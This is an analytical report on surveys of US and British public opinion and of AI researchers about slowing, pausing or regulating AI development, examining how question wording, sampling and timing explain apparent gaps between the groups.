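# Public and expert attitudes toward slowing AI development: what the surveys show and what explains the gap

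## What is being compared, and what could a gap mean?

Surveys in the United States and Britain have found more support for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) among the general public than other surveys have found among AI researchers. Slowing means any policy or choice that makes AI development slower than it would otherwise be, without stopping it. The idea that the two groups differ dates back to at least 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that advocates a more cautious path, published a poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw in it "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", as Vox reported in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. But the poll had sampled only ordinary Americans, so Clark was relying on his impression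 of elite opinion.

In September 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In the autumn of 2023, 35% of AI researchers preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 29-point gap between the 64% and the 35% means very little.

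The two groups answered different questions. The public judged the present pace, while the researchers chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes a common objection to slowing, that a rival country would pull ahead. The samples differ in more than expertise, since one consists of American adults and the other of people who had published at six leading AI venues. The answers were also given three years apart, and in that time the heads of some leading AI companies began calling for a slowdown. Only a paired survey, which puts the same question to a public sample and an expert sample, removes the difference in questions, and it helps with the difference in timing only if both groups answer at about the same time.

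### Five questions that reports run together

A person can hold any one of these five views without holding the next: that AI is developing too fast, that it should slow down, that it should be paused, that superintelligence should be banned, and that AI should be regulated. Press reports and campaigners tend to treat findings on all five as a single finding.

A pace question offers answers such as "too fast", "too slowly" and "about right", and mentions no policy. Someone who picks "too fast" may still believe that government action to slow AI would do more harm than good, or that nobody could carry it out. Results also vary with wording. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey that allowed "not sure" as an answer, in which 63% said too quickly, 19% the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. *Blue-collar jobs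 among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a Fox News poll that asked about the *use* of AI rather than its development, and 6 in 10 registered voters called that too quick. YouGov (2026) asked Americans two similar pace questions about three weeks apart. On the first, 71% said too fast. On the second, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents did, so the overall share must have been lower.

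Wanting AI slowed goes a step further, because it implies a change of course. CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that in September 2026 Americans on balance wanted AI slowed and very few wanted it stopped, though most also thought their country had to develop it faster than China. Those wishes are compatible if everyone slows down and the United States stays ahead, but they are hard to reconcile otherwise. Some pollsters tie speed to something else people value. In a poll that Axios covered in *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted it created quickly even if that meant mistakes. With only those two options, a respondent who cares only about quality would have to choose "slowly".

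Journalists then report one kind of answer as another. AURN News (2025) ran that same result, a preference about how companies should work, under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*. Conversely, Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reported young adults' answers to a pace question in the September 2026 poll as a view that the technology "should be slowed". In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a "careful approach" to rapid advancement, and the Fox News headline reported this as voters saying "go slow".

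A pause is a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI systems, usually until a stated condition is met. In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked the same 2,000 American adults about several policies, in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. So at least about a tenth of adults supported slow, regulated development without supporting the pause. Because the survey item combined slower development with regulation, we can't tell how many of its supporters wanted each.

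Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, means systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Support for banning it depends heavily on what other options a survey offers. In September 2023, 63% of voters told the AI Policy Institute's pollsters that regulation should actively prevent it, as Vox reported in *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Only 30% of adults in the Bryson Gillette survey said that nobody should ever develop it, but about another third chose an option to allow development only after the technology is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Someone can support a ban on superintelligence and still want other AI, such as medical AI, developed at full speed.

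Regulation is the loosest of the five. In early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Rules on privacy, labelling or liability could satisfy many of them without slowing development.

Some statistical evidence suggests that support for slowing AI and support for banning it are distinct attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that measured the two separately, each on a seven-point scale. They correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Conservatives favoured bans more than liberals did, but political orientation made no difference to support for slowing. However, the slowing measure also partly captures views on regulation,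 because two of its three statements concern *government regulation* that slows AI. A person who wants a slower pace but dislikes regulation would therefore score low.

### Samples and errors

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a known population, so that nearly everyone has a chance of selection. The Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC), which ran the September 2026 poll, uses a standing panel recruited this way. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the process for a July 2026 poll. Staff pick households at random from a list that covers about 97% of US households, recruit them by post, telephone, email or a visit, and then draw panel members at random for each survey.

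An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers from which a pollster selects and weights respondents to resemble the population. YouGov (2026) uses this method. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that a Rutgers University team also used it to survey 5,154 adults in July 2026, filling quotas for age, gender, race and region and then reweighting. The method is cheap and often accurate, but it assumes that volunteers think like non-volunteers with the same characteristics. That assumption may not hold for questions about AI, because people who answer surveys online may be more at ease with software than other people are. The Rutgers team also weighted by internet use, which partly addresses this concern.

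The margin of error measures how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in sampling. At the usual 95% level, about 19 samples in 20 fall within it. For a simple random sample of *n* people it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 2.9 percentage points for the 1,165 people in AP-NORC's July poll. AP-NORC reports 3.7 points because a weighted sample gives less precise estimates than a simple random sample of the same size. Statisticians call this loss the design effect. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a design effect of 1.68 makes 1,330 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample of 2,000, but its margin of ±2.2 points doesn't allow for the design effect. The gap between two independent polls has a wider margin than either poll. If each has a margin of 3.7 points, the margin for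 the difference is about 5.2. For opt-in panels, these calculations hold only if the weighting makes the sample representative.

Nonresponse bias occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and the margin of error doesn't account for it. AP-NORC's cumulative response rate in July was 7.4%, after refusals at both recruitment and the survey itself. Among the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted, 15% took part. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if nonrespondents hold the same views as respondents. But if 35% of the researchers who replied wanted slower progress, compared with 45% of those who didn't reply, the true share would be 0.15 × 35 + 0.85 × 45, or 43.5%. A larger sample with the same response rate would not reduce that 8.5-point error. Pollsters can weight a sample of the public to match a census, but no census of AI experts exists, and each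 survey's organisers decide whom to recruit as an expert.

### When slowing is worthwhile

Two people may answer the same question on the same day and still disagree. A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Slowing is worthwhile when

r × H > C

where *r* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe that slowing brings, *H* is the harm that the catastrophe would do, and *C* is the cost of delay, such as treatments that arrive later or income forgone. *H* and *C* have to be in the same units, whatever these are.

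In an invented example where r = 0.01 and H = 1,000, slowing gains 10. A person who puts C at 5 favours slowing, and a person who puts C at 20 does not, although they agree entirely about the danger. A third person who also puts C at 20 but believes that r = 0.03 expects a gain of 30, and so favours slowing. The first and third people would give a pollster the same answer for different reasons.

*r* is how much slowing down would reduce the probability of catastrophe, not the probability itself. Someone who thinks disaster is 20% likely at any speed has an *r* of zero and, in this model, no reason to slow down. If another person puts the chance at only 2% but expects a slower pace to halve it, their *r* is 0.01. *r* can also be negative, if slowing down at careful companies gives the lead to careless ones. So a survey of how worried people are about extinction doesn't measure whether slowing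 down makes sense given their own beliefs.

Each policy also has its own *r* and *C*, so the same person can give different answers to the five questions. The person with *C* = 5 for a modest slowdown might estimate that a full pause would cut the risk by 0.015, with *C* = 20. The gain of 15 is less than 20, so this person can consistently support slowing and oppose a pause.

The model is crude. It assumes a single catastrophe and people who weigh expected gains against costs, and it has no separate term for the everyday harms of AI, so those have to be counted in *C*. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report in the Los Angeles Times, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. For someone in his position, delay may be a benefit. *C* would then be negative, and slowing would pass the test even if *r* were zero.

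### Four explanations of a gap

If a gap remains once question, sample and date match, one explanation is that the public misunderstands what AI systems do or how developers control them, and so sets *r* too high. Many researchers believe something similar. Of those Grace and colleagues asked, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

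Conversely, the public may judge the risk better than experts do. This claim also concerns *r*, and it is about calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. People who know how to build a system may not be good at forecasting what it will do to a society, because that is a different skill.

A third explanation is that the public and experts agree on *r* but want different things. The public may attach a larger *H* to the same catastrophe or a smaller *C* to the same delay. Technical instruction would not close this gap, because neither side has made an error.

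Distrust instead affects whether expert testimony changes *r* at all. A listener may discount an interested expert, meaning one who gains or loses money, status or work depending on whether others follow the advice. Suppose someone with C = 20 and H = 1,000 starts from r = 0.03 and then hears experts put it at 0.01. If the listener gives the experts' figure a weight *w* and their own figure the remainder, the gain from slowing becomes 30 − 20*w*, which is greater than C only when *w* is below one half. The listener then still favours slowing if *w* is below one half and opposes it if *w* is above, so two people with the same starting figures can hear the same evidence and disagree.

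These explanations can all be true at once. Even the first two are compatible, because a person may be wrong about how a chatbot works and still come closer than its designers to the right *r*. Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk and trust in AI companies each predicted support for slowing AI development after controlling for the other. One would expect this result if more than one process were at work, but correlations from a single survey cannot establish causes.

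A poll answer alone cannot distinguish these explanations. People may say "slow it down" because of a high *r*, a high *H*, a low *C* or a refusal to defer. Questions about worry have the same problem. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents who called a scenario concerning may have thought it especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that they cannot tell which from the data. To distinguish the explanations, researchers have to ask people for their probabilities, what they would give up to lower them, and whose word would change their minds.

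## What do polls in the United States and Britain find?

### American results

In three US polls in 2026, between 63% and 71% of adults said AI was developing too fast. The latest was by AP-NORC, which interviewed 2,140 members of its probability panel on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The highest figure, 71%, comes from an opt-in survey that YouGov ran for The Economist, which Tech Newsday covered in May (*Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the lowest, 63%, from 5,119 members of a probability panel who answered on 17–23 February.

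The "too fast" share was almost the same in both polls, even though 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure" and AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its sample. Pew found fewer people content with the pace (19%, against 27% in AP-NORC's poll) and fewer who thought it too slow (2%, against 8%). The polls were seven months apart, so a change in opinion could be hiding some other effect, but nothing in the comparison suggests that people without a view inflate the "too fast" share. The nearly equal "too fast" shares also suggest that the warnings from AI company staff in early September changed few minds about pace.

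A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had *expected*. This doesn't show that they wanted it to slow down, since someone can be surprised by the pace and pleased with it.

In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 Americans whether slowing AI development was a good or bad thing. 55% said good, 13% said bad, and 32% were unsure or gave no answer. That 32% is twice the share who told Pew they were unsure about AI's pace, perhaps because judging a slowdown means thinking about who would carry it out and what its drawbacks would be. Among people with an opinion, about four in five thought slowing was good. The YouGov poll for CBS News that found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. More of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote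 it.

Two American polls on pausing AI development, both from the first half of September, found levels of support 20 points apart. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described a bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. A few days later, the British firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico whether AI development should pause or continue. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know.

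The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey offered both a ban and a conditional halt as options for superintelligence and for "expert-level" AI. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls compiled by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the results for expert-level AI: 17% said nobody should ever develop it, 40% wanted a halt until developers prove it safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

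Regulation is more popular than any of these. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of American adults thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Public Citizen lists both figures. The second is among the better evidence on slowing because respondents had to accept delay in exchange for rules, though it does not show that they wanted delay for its own sake.

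Despite agreeing on caution, American voters are split over who should oversee AI. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about a tenth opposed any regulation.

### British results

Public First asked the same question for Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States on 13–15 September 2026. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. Irtafax (2026) reports that between 31% and 40% in each country preferred to continue. Digi24 described the results as a majority for suspending development, although no country's figure exceeded 51%.

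Public First found support for a pause just under 3 points higher in Britain than in the United States, a gap that could be due to sampling error. It stated a margin of error of 2.2 points for each country, which makes the margin for the difference about 3.1 points even before allowing for weighting.

Later that month, the polling firm Opinium asked British adults a similar question for the radio station LBC, but with a third option. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted a pause in the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, while 18% wanted development to stop altogether. In total, 55% wanted at least a pause, which is close to Public First's 51% despite the different format. Almost one person in four also told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the recent warnings, though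 self-reports are not always reliable.

Most of the other British evidence concerns regulation or general worry, and none of it measures support for slowing. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that in spring 2024 more than four in five people in the United Kingdom wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the highest share among 11 countries. In the Opinium poll for LBC, 69% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) describes strong support for tighter rules and government-backed retraining in a King's College London study, with fieldwork by Opinium on 16–22 April 2026. *The British reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) found that British demand for transparency and control was above the international average of 80%.

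As in the United States, rules about how people use AI could satisfy much of this demand without slowing AI development. The harms that Britons name most often also concern how people use AI. In a June 2026 survey by the national statistics office, 81% said AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent and 63% mentioned cybercrime (ONS, 2026). Across their 11 countries, Sacchi and Buzzelli found that demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Those respondents seem to have cared about how gains and losses are distributed, which is a separate question from how fast AI develops.

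Broader measures of worry are just as hard to translate into a policy. YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 29% of them very concerned. In 2026, 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 50% of Americans and 35% of people in continental Europe. Dessewffy (2026) reports those figures in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* and interprets the survey as showing a demand for rules rather than bans.

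Britons are divided when pollsters ask them to choose between caution and national ambition on AI. Public First found in 2024 that 43% of adults prioritized responsible development and 39% prioritized staying at the frontier of AI. In September 2026, 53% of Britons told the same firm they would accept their country falling behind if that made AI safer, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). The two questions were worded differently, so the rise from 43% to 53% may not reflect any change in opinion.

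### How questions and sponsors move the answers

| Kind of question | Poll, date and sample | Choice offered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | AP-NORC, 24–28 Sept 2026, 2,140 US adults | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% | Los Angeles Times |
| Pace | Economist/YouGov, May 2026, US adults | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
| Pace | Pew, 17–23 Feb 2026, 5,119 US adults | Too quickly, right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% | Pew Research Center |
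| Slowing | Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026, 1,277 Americans | Good thing, bad thing, unsure or no answer | 55%, 13%, 32% | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Slowing | CBS/YouGov, 16–18 Sept 2026, 2,051 US adults | Options included slowing and stopping | Slowing preferred; very few for stopping | CBS News |
| Slowing | Ipsos, March 2026, Americans | Agree or disagree that AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree | Public Citizen |
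| Trade-off | Harris, 2025, Americans | Slowly and right first time, or quickly with mistakes | 77%, 23% | Axios |
| Trade-off | Fox News, 12–15 Dec 2025, 1,001 US voters | Careful to manage risks, or rapid to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10, 2 in 10 | Balara |
| Trade-off | Public First, 2024, UK adults | Responsible development, or staying at the frontier | 43%, 39% | Public First |
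| Pause | Public First for Politico, 13–15 Sept 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause to reduce risks, continue for benefits, don't know | 48%, 31%, 22% | The Blaze |
| Pause | Same poll, over 2,000 UK adults | Same | 51% pause | Digi24 |
| Pause | Opinium, Sept 2026, UK adults | Options included a pause until safeguards exist and stopping altogether | 37% pause, 18% stop | LBC |
| Pause and ban | Data for Progress, Sept 2026, over 1,300 US likely voters | Support or oppose a described bill | 68%, 25% | Common Dreams |
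| Regulation | Gallup, 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour | Public Citizen |
| Regulation | Opinium, Sept 2026, UK adults | More or less regulation | 69%, 6% | LBC |

The "don't know" option explains part of the 20-point difference between the two American polls on pausing. In the Data for Progress poll, 7% of respondents took neither side, compared with 22% in the Public First poll. Among those who took a side, 73% backed the bill in the first poll and 61% backed the pause in the second, a difference of about 12 points.

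Differences in question wording probably explain much of the remaining gap. The bill's pause would last until a regulator was created and came with a ban on superintelligence, so a respondent who cared only about the ban could support the whole package. To choose the pause in Public First's question, respondents had to accept that AI was already good enough and reject an alternative that promised significant benefits. Neither option fully suited someone who feared the risks but still hoped for better medical AI. The samples also differed, with likely voters in one poll and all adults in the other.

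Forced choices produce larger majorities because they remove the undecided. In the Harris poll, the two answers add up to 100%. Its question attached delayed breakthroughs to the slow option, but it attached mistakes to the fast one, and few people will choose those. In the 2024 British question, the alternative to responsible development was a place at the frontier, which many people want. The cautious option won by four points there and by 54 in the Harris poll. The polls also differ in country, year and pollster, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the different alternatives.

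Agree-or-disagree items have a different weakness, acquiescence, which is the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. It affects people with weak opinions most. In the Ipsos survey of March 2026, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with its advance, so at least 42% agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, so this doesn't prove that anyone agreed out of habit. But acquiescence could explain why support was higher than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, which found 55% in favour and 32% undecided. If both polls reflect the same underlying opinion, support would reach 66% if about a third of the undecided agreed with a statement put in front of them. A pollster can check for this by asking half the sample whether they agree that AI should speed up.

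Only 2 in 10 voters in the Fox News poll chose rapid development, even though that option included the reason "to stay ahead of countries like China". Fox News did not ask them whether they would accept losing that race. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But that careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it also offered a security benefit. When pollsters ask about competition separately, as CBS News did, many Americans say they want to win. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Donald Trump's voters told Public First that their country must not fall behind, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

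Sponsors can affect a poll's result by choosing the wording, choosing which answers to publish, or being known to respondents. In the United States the highest figures for slowing and pausing come from organisations that campaign for them or sympathise with the campaign: 72% for slowing in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 64% for an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's, and 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill. The media polls of September 2026 found 55% and 48%. The results on pace don't depend on campaigners, though, since AP-NORC, Pew and The Economist all found large majorities. Gallup found 80% support for rules even if they slow development, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness that has no obvious reason to want that answer.

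A publisher can also slant its summary of a poll without changing the data. Public Citizen states that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", yet its own list includes the survey in which only 17% would ban expert-level AI permanently. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, published a British survey in 2024 under the title *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*, although only a minority, 39%, expected AI to make society better and 31% expected it to make things worse.

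None of these comparisons isolates the wording, because the pollster, the date and the sample change with it. In a split-sample experiment, a pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so any difference beyond chance comes from the version. The early polling came closest to this in spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain AI research. YouGov tried three framings of the proposal and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, then surveyed 2,444 Americans in April. It described the signers only as "some" technology leaders, whereas one YouGov version had given a number above 1,000, and it added that other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

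Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the lower figure. That may be right, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and support was still 60%. The sample could matter as much as the framing, since Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, an opt-in panel. It also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and found 70% in favour. Monmouth University had used very similar wording three months earlier and found 55%. Either opinion moved by 15 points in three months, or two pollsters can differ by that much with almost the same question. A ten-point difference between polls is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording.

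Descriptions of AI itself may have a larger effect. When Monmouth described it as "computers that can think for themselves", 9% of Americans expected more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities left out that description and used a finer scale of answers, 48% did.

Across these polls, people who think AI is moving too fast outnumber those who think it is moving too slowly by at least eight to one. More people support slowing or pausing than oppose it in every American poll in the table that measured both, regardless of who paid for the poll or what alternative it offered. Few people want to speed AI up. In 2023, 8% did, and the share is no higher than 23% even in forced-choice questions.

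The size of the majority is much less certain. Polls taken within days of each other have found 48% and 68% support for a pause, and support is around half when the question is neutrally worded and lets people say they are undecided. A permanent ban on AI development loses much of its support when people can choose a conditional halt instead. None of the questions measures how long a delay people would accept.

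### Differences between groups

Americans' answers differ by party, but the most common answer is usually the same in both parties. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The Sanders–Casar bill had the support of 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, a gap of 9 points between the parties. In the Public First poll, 58% of voters on the left wanted a pause. Trump voters were in effect evenly split, with 44% wanting a pause and 40% wanting to continue, because the margin of error for a subgroup is larger than 2.2 points. CBS News found that views didn't follow party or age closely, and that people who expected job losses tended to view AI more negatively.

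This partisan divide seems to be recent. Rethink Priorities found no difference by party in support for a pause in 2023. In August of that year, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans saw AI as a potential threat to human existence, according to DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023). By October 2026, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The polls asked different questions, but the difference in wording doesn't obviously explain the gap between the parties.

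Partisans' answers may partly reflect who is president. In 2024, under a Democratic administration, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under Trump, who opposes slowing AI, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so.

Polls differ on which age group is most cautious. In the May 2026 YouGov poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, the highest share of any age group, while a third of younger adults thought the pace was about right. The oldest group was also the most cautious in the Harris poll, where Axios reported that 91% of baby boomers favoured going slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. But in AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people aged 60 or older, and Fox News found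 that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach.

The polls disagree about which age group is more cautious, and the type of sample may explain why. YouGov, Harris and Rethink Priorities use online volunteers, and all three found that the oldest respondents were the most cautious. AP-NORC and Fox News use probability samples, and both found that the young were more cautious. Dates don't explain the difference, because the two kinds of poll alternate over 2025 and 2026. Five polls are too few to be sure, but older people who volunteer for online surveys could well differ from others their age.

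When polls ask about harm rather than pace, younger people are more negative about AI than older people. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the October 2026 poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Younger people also use chatbots far more, so their pessimism doesn't come from unfamiliarity.

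Women are more cautious than men in both countries. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. In the Fox News poll, women were more likely to favour a careful approach. Dessewffy reports that men were more positive about AI in all nine countries in the 2026 survey, including Britain.

### Change since 2023 and the place of AI among other concerns

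Worry about AI has grown since 2023, but the polls don't show that support for slowing it has grown too. Few pollsters have asked the same question repeatedly, so Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* calls for standardised tracking in both countries. The share of American voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose from 56% to 63% in the two years to December 2025, according to Balara, with the largest increases among liberals and people under 30. The share of Americans who wanted more regulation of the AI industry rose by 15 points to 72% between 2023 and 2024, according to the YouGov polls that Public Citizen lists.

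Demand for regulation may have levelled off since then. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 69% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg's figure was 65% in early 2026. The October 2026 poll put it at 67%, according to *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a news report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

The best available comparison of support for a pause over time is between two polls that offered a counterargument or a competing benefit and let people stay undecided. In April 2023, 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it. In September 2026, 48% supported one and 31% opposed it. Between the two polls, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, and leading figures in the industry began to call for a slower pace. Because the pollsters and questions differed, small changes in either direction could easily go undetected, though a large rise in support would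 be harder to miss.

The trend in Britain is even less clear. ITIF's 2024 survey found more people hopeful than fearful about AI's effect on society. King's College London (2026) found in April that the public was more negative than positive, with many people unsure. These results are consistent with growing pessimism, but the two studies used different questions.

People may also tell a pollster that AI should slow down and then give it no further thought. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When it asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The group warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because someone asked.

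AI has risen in importance since then, though how far depends on the question. In June 2026, just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries, including Britain and the United States, placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It ranked above immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). When the ONS asked British adults that month about the important issues facing the country *today*, the leading answers were the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%).

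American voters who want AI slowed have no obvious party to turn to. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The issue has reached the 2026 midterm campaign mainly through data centres, which about two-thirds of Americans don't want built. Blocking them would slow AI, but people can object to a data centre for local reasons without having an opinion about the pace of research.

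## What do AI researchers and industry figures say?

The longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at top AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The 2023 round is the best baseline because it was the largest and came well before the heads of leading AI companies began calling for a slower pace.

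### Conference authors in 2023

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Of the respondents, 4.8% chose much slower, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

Similar shares of authors wanted slower (35%) and faster (38%) development, but three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". About 80% chose the current speed or one step either side of it. Either camp can claim a majority by including those who chose the current speed, since 62% wanted that speed or slower and 65% wanted that speed or faster.

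Whether researchers want slower progress depends partly on the current pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in which METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. If the whole field had accelerated in the same way, a respondent who still thought the 2023 speed ideal would have to answer "slower" today. In the extreme case, the share wanting slower progress would rise from 35% to 62% without anyone changing their mind. This is more an upper limit than an estimate, because people get used to a new pace, METR studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report.

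The same researchers each received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
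| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five adding to 100% | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Only 35% wanted slower progress. If the groups that answered the two questions had similar views, at least 23% of respondents saw a 5% or greater chance of something like extinction and still did not want AI to slow down. They may have thought that slowing would do little to reduce the danger, or that its drawbacks would be too great. A different remedy had more support, with 70% wanting society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

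### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that 34% of respondents preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The share of respondents choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%, which leaves about 25% for "somewhat slower".

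| Preferred rate of progress | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The overall share wanting slower progress hardly changed in 14 months, while the share wanting faster progress fell by about four points. If everyone in both rounds had answered the pace question, chance could account for a difference of about three points, slightly less than the fall. But AI Impacts asks only part of the sample many of its questions, and if the pace question was one of them, chance could account for a larger difference. The increase in "much slower" answers is stronger evidence of a change, because it would exceed the range expected by chance even if only a quarter of each sample had answered.

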